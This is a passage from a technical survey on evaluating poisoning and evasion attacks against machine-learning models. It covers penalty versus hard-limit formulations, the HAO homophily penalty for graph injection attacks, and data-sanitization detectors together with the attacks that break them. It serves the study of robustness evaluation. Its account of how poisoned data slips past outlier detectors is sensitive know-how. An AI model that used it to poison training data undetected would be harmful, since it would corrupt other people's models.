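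Researchers who train one model on several tasks face the same problem, because they often minimise a weighted sum of the tasks' losses. Since they are minimising, a weighted sum can reach the whole front when it is convex rather than concave. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) notes that if all the losses are convex, trying every set of weights is enough to explore the front. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) points out that otherwise a weighted sum finds only the convex part, whatever the weights.

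Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) proved in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* that a weighted sum can miss some optimal trade-offs even in simple linear networks too small to fit all the tasks at once. The solutions it misses tend to balance the tasks. An attack with moderate effect and moderate noticeability is a similar compromise, so an evaluation that only varies λ could miss the attacks of most interest. Attacks on graphs and knowledge graphs are especially likely to have dents in their trade-off fronts because their edits are all or nothing.

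Hu, Xian and colleagues suggest randomisation as a remedy. In the six-edit example, the attacker could make edits C to F every time and add A with probability 5/6. The average risk would be 0.87 and the average effect 12.17, slightly better than the attack that the penalty misses. This works if the limit applies to the average risk, but not against an observer who rejects every dataset with a risk above 0.9, because the attack has a risk of 0.97 whenever it includes A.

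Another option is to search for the whole front. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) describes both approaches for evasion attacks on images. One version maximises the attack's strength within bounds on the change to each pixel. The other treats strength and visibility as separate objectives and uses an evolutionary algorithm to improve a population of candidates, which can cover many trade-offs in one run.

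### Homophily as a penalty

Chen and colleagues added their reward for homophily to graph injection attacks through a penalised objective, the Harmonious Adversarial Objective, or HAO. It is meant to enforce homophily unnoticeability, their limit on how far the distribution of similarity between neighbours may shift. In their notation, the attacker solves

> minimise L_atk(f(G′)) − λ·C(G, G′),
>
> subject to ‖G′ − G‖ ≤ Δ.

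Here G′ is the altered graph, f is the model, and L_atk is a loss that falls as the model makes more errors. C is the average homophily of the injected nodes. In the notation of the four forms, J is −L_atk and U is −C, so the objective rewards connecting each injected node to nodes that resemble it. The cap on the number and size of the changes remains a hard constraint.

Chen and colleagues rejected a hard limit on homophily because an injection attack can't easily enforce it edge by edge, the way Nettack applies its degree test. Without a penalty, the optimiser makes the new nodes so unlike their targets that removing every edge that broke the limit would remove all the injected edges. Because h_u is a differentiable function of the features, adding a penalty lets the optimiser balance damage against homophily at every step.

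This argument applies only to hard constraints added after the optimisation. A search could instead keep the features within the limit throughout, or raise λ until the attack complied. Either way, the researcher would know that the finished attack met the definition, which a penalty alone doesn't ensure.

The penalty also differs from the definition because it rewards any increase in homophily, while the definition restricts rises as well as falls. If the graph's nodes typically have a homophily of 0.5, raising the injected nodes' homophily from 0.5 to 0.9 would improve their score under HAO but make them less typical of the graph. Chen and colleagues prove that HAO shifts the distribution no more than the same attack without it, but the proof relies on their assumption that each node's features encode its label exactly.

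As λ increased, the attack did slightly less damage to an ordinary graph neural network and more to the defences that filter out dissimilar neighbours. With a large enough λ, both kinds of model became less accurate than one that ignored the edges. The penalty was used only to choose the altered graph, and the damage was measured without it. Comparing attacks by J − λU instead could be misleading, since that value could improve simply because U fell.

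One version of HAO uses different weights for edges and features, since an edge is either present or absent while features can change gradually. The analyst must then choose two weights, and neither has an obvious meaning outside the experiment. The model is fixed in these evasion attacks, but in poisoning, changing λ also changes the model the victim trains.

### A penalty on poisoned training data

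In *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018) added a penalty to an existing poisoning attack on methods that choose which features a model should use. The original attack kept its poisoned record x within fixed bounds on each feature. In a replication of one of its experiments, the record ended up on the edge of those bounds, although nothing in the data justified placing the edge there. Widening the bounds allows the record to do more damage but makes it easier to distinguish from ordinary records.

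They replaced the attacker's objective W with

> W′ = W − φ·Λ(x),

where Λ measures how easily an outlier detector would find x, and φ plays the role of λ. They considered two versions of Λ. The first is zero if x is within a chosen distance of the nearest ordinary record and infinite otherwise. This is a hard constraint written as a penalty, so changing φ has no effect and the analyst sets the distance instead. It also gives a gradient search no warning before the record reaches the boundary.

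The second version is a power of the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour. Frederickson and colleagues left it out of their experiments because the attack often got stuck at a poor solution, which they attribute to a discontinuous objective. The distance changes continuously as x moves, but its gradient changes abruptly when a different record becomes the k-th nearest. A penalty can therefore have a well-defined best solution that a particular search fails to find.

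An attacker rarely knows which detector the defender uses and has to choose a substitute. The score then measures how well the attack evades that substitute.

### Data that named detectors accept

A feasible set makes the choice of detector explicit. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) models a defender who trains only on records in such a set, and distinguishes sets fixed in advance from sets the defender calculates from the possibly poisoned data. If the defender calculates the set from that data, the attacker may be able to shift its boundary as well as stay within it.

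Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, define the set as

> F_β = {(x, y) : s_β(x, y) < τ_y}.

Here x is a record's features, y is its label, s_β is an anomaly score, and β holds what the detector learned from the data. The threshold τ_y makes the detector discard the most anomalous 5% of each class. They tested five detectors:

| Detector | A record is anomalous if it is |
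|---|---|
| L2 | Far from the average record of its class |
| Slab | Far from that average along the line between the two class averages |
| Loss | Badly fitted by a model trained on all the data |
| SVD | Far from the main directions in which the data vary |
| k-NN | Far from its fifth nearest neighbour |

The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the victim's training method, and could add poisoned records equal to 3% of the clean ones, or about 124 records for the email dataset Enron. The victim ran one of the five detectors, removed the records it flagged, and trained a linear classifier on the rest. An attack counted as successful only if it did substantial damage whichever detector the victim used. The table gives the error rate for the strongest attack tested on each dataset, with the detector that limited the damage most.

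| Dataset | Task | Error without poisoning | Error after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Spam or legitimate email | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB | Positive or negative film review | 12% | 29% |
| Dogfish | Photograph of a dog or a fish | 1% | 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 | Handwritten 1 or 7 | 0.7% | Hardly changed |

Each detector discarded more records than the attacker had added. The attacks succeeded on the first three datasets because the detectors discarded too few of the poisoned records.

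These are availability attacks, so a victim who tested the Enron classifier on clean emails would see it misclassify about a quarter of them. Koh and colleagues also limit their claim to automated detectors. They note that a poisoned email could look odd to a person, since its word counts might not correspond to any grammatical sentence.

The guarantee depends on knowing the detector's settings. When the victim used a different training algorithm or loss function from the one the attacker expected, the attacks still worked against four of the detectors, but the loss detector reduced the damage considerably. The loss detector's feasible set depends on the trained model, so an attacker who mispredicts the model also gets the set's boundary wrong.

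The poisoned data can move the boundary too. The effect was small at 3% poison, where accounting for it raised the error on Enron by only a few percentage points. It was larger when Koh and colleagues allowed 30% poison on MNIST-1-7. An attack that treated the boundary as fixed raised the error by 1.1 points, while one that accounted for the movement raised it by 7.5 points.

### Limits that are too loose or too strict

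If the limit in an evaluation is looser than a real observer's, the attacker can use edits that the observer would catch, and the model looks weaker than it is. A limit that is too strict excludes attacks that would succeed in practice, so the model looks safer than it is. In the six-edit example, if the observer tolerates a risk of 0.10, an evaluation with a limit of 0.5 would report an effect of 8, when the real attacker could achieve only 3. If the observer tolerates 0.9, a limit of 0.10 would give an effect of 3 instead of 12.

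The experiments by Koh and colleagues show how much a single detector can matter. With 1% poison and all five detectors considered, their attack raised the error on Dogfish to 5% and hardly affected MNIST-1-7. Without the slab detector, the error was 8% on Dogfish and 4% on MNIST-1-7. Leaving this detector out of an evaluation would therefore make the MNIST-1-7 classifier look vulnerable, although a simple filter that needs little computation protects it.

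If clean versions of the dataset routinely exceed a limit, that limit is probably too strict for an evaluation, because few real observers would tolerate the false alarms.

A low measured effect can also come from a weak search. Koh and colleagues developed three attacks and ran them on Enron with the same detectors and the same 3% of poison, producing errors of 18.3%, 22.5% and 23.7%. Running only the first would have led them to underestimate the danger, even with a perfectly chosen limit. Any attack's result is therefore a lower bound on what the best attack could do.

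*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* calculates an upper bound on the victim's loss that holds whatever the attacker does. Without such a bound, a researcher can't tell whether an attack failed because the model is robust or because the attack is weak. According to Koh and colleagues, the bound shows that the L2 and slab detectors together protect MNIST-1-7 well when the share of poison is low. Their attacks on that dataset therefore probably didn't fail because of a poor search.

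### Curves of effect against noticeability

A single limit gives a single number, and readers may disagree about whether the limit was realistic. It is better to report the highest effect found at every level of noticeability:

> J⋆(δ) = the maximum of J(θ⋆) over all attacks with U(D̂ | D) ≤ δ.

This curve can never fall as δ rises, because a looser limit still allows every attack that a stricter one does. If a search finds a less effective attack at a higher limit, the researcher should use the better one already found at the lower limit. Readers can then look up the effect at whatever limit they consider realistic.

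The curve also makes it easier to compare models. Suppose an attack lowers one model's accuracy by 2 percentage points at a limit of 0.1 and by 20 at a limit of 0.5, while it lowers another's by 6 and 9 points. The first model is more robust at the stricter limit but less robust at the looser one. If a paper reported only one limit, either model could appear more robust, depending on which limit it used.

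Jo and colleagues come close to reporting such curves. For each of four measures, they plot noticeability against the model's accuracy at five attack rates, with separate points for ordinary attacks and for those adapted to the measure. Koh and colleagues instead plot the error rate against the share of poison, with the detectors' thresholds fixed. Varying the thresholds too would show how much clean data a victim must discard to keep the damage to a given level.

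An evaluation that uses a penalty can produce a curve by trying many values of λ, but the horizontal axis should show the resulting U, not λ. The researcher should also search directly under several hard limits, in case varying λ misses part of the front. Each point requires retraining the victim's model, preferably several times, so a complete curve can take a lot of computation, but even a few well-spaced limits are more informative than one.

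Curves based on different measures are hard to compare, because a homophily shift of 0.1 has no fixed relation to a summed risk of 0.1. One solution is to put the observer's detection rate on the horizontal axis, at a fixed false-alarm rate such as 1%. To measure this, the researcher needs several clean and several poisoned datasets. The researcher also has to state who the observer is, because the same attack would have a different curve for a moderator who reads a sample of new facts than for a program that scores all of them.
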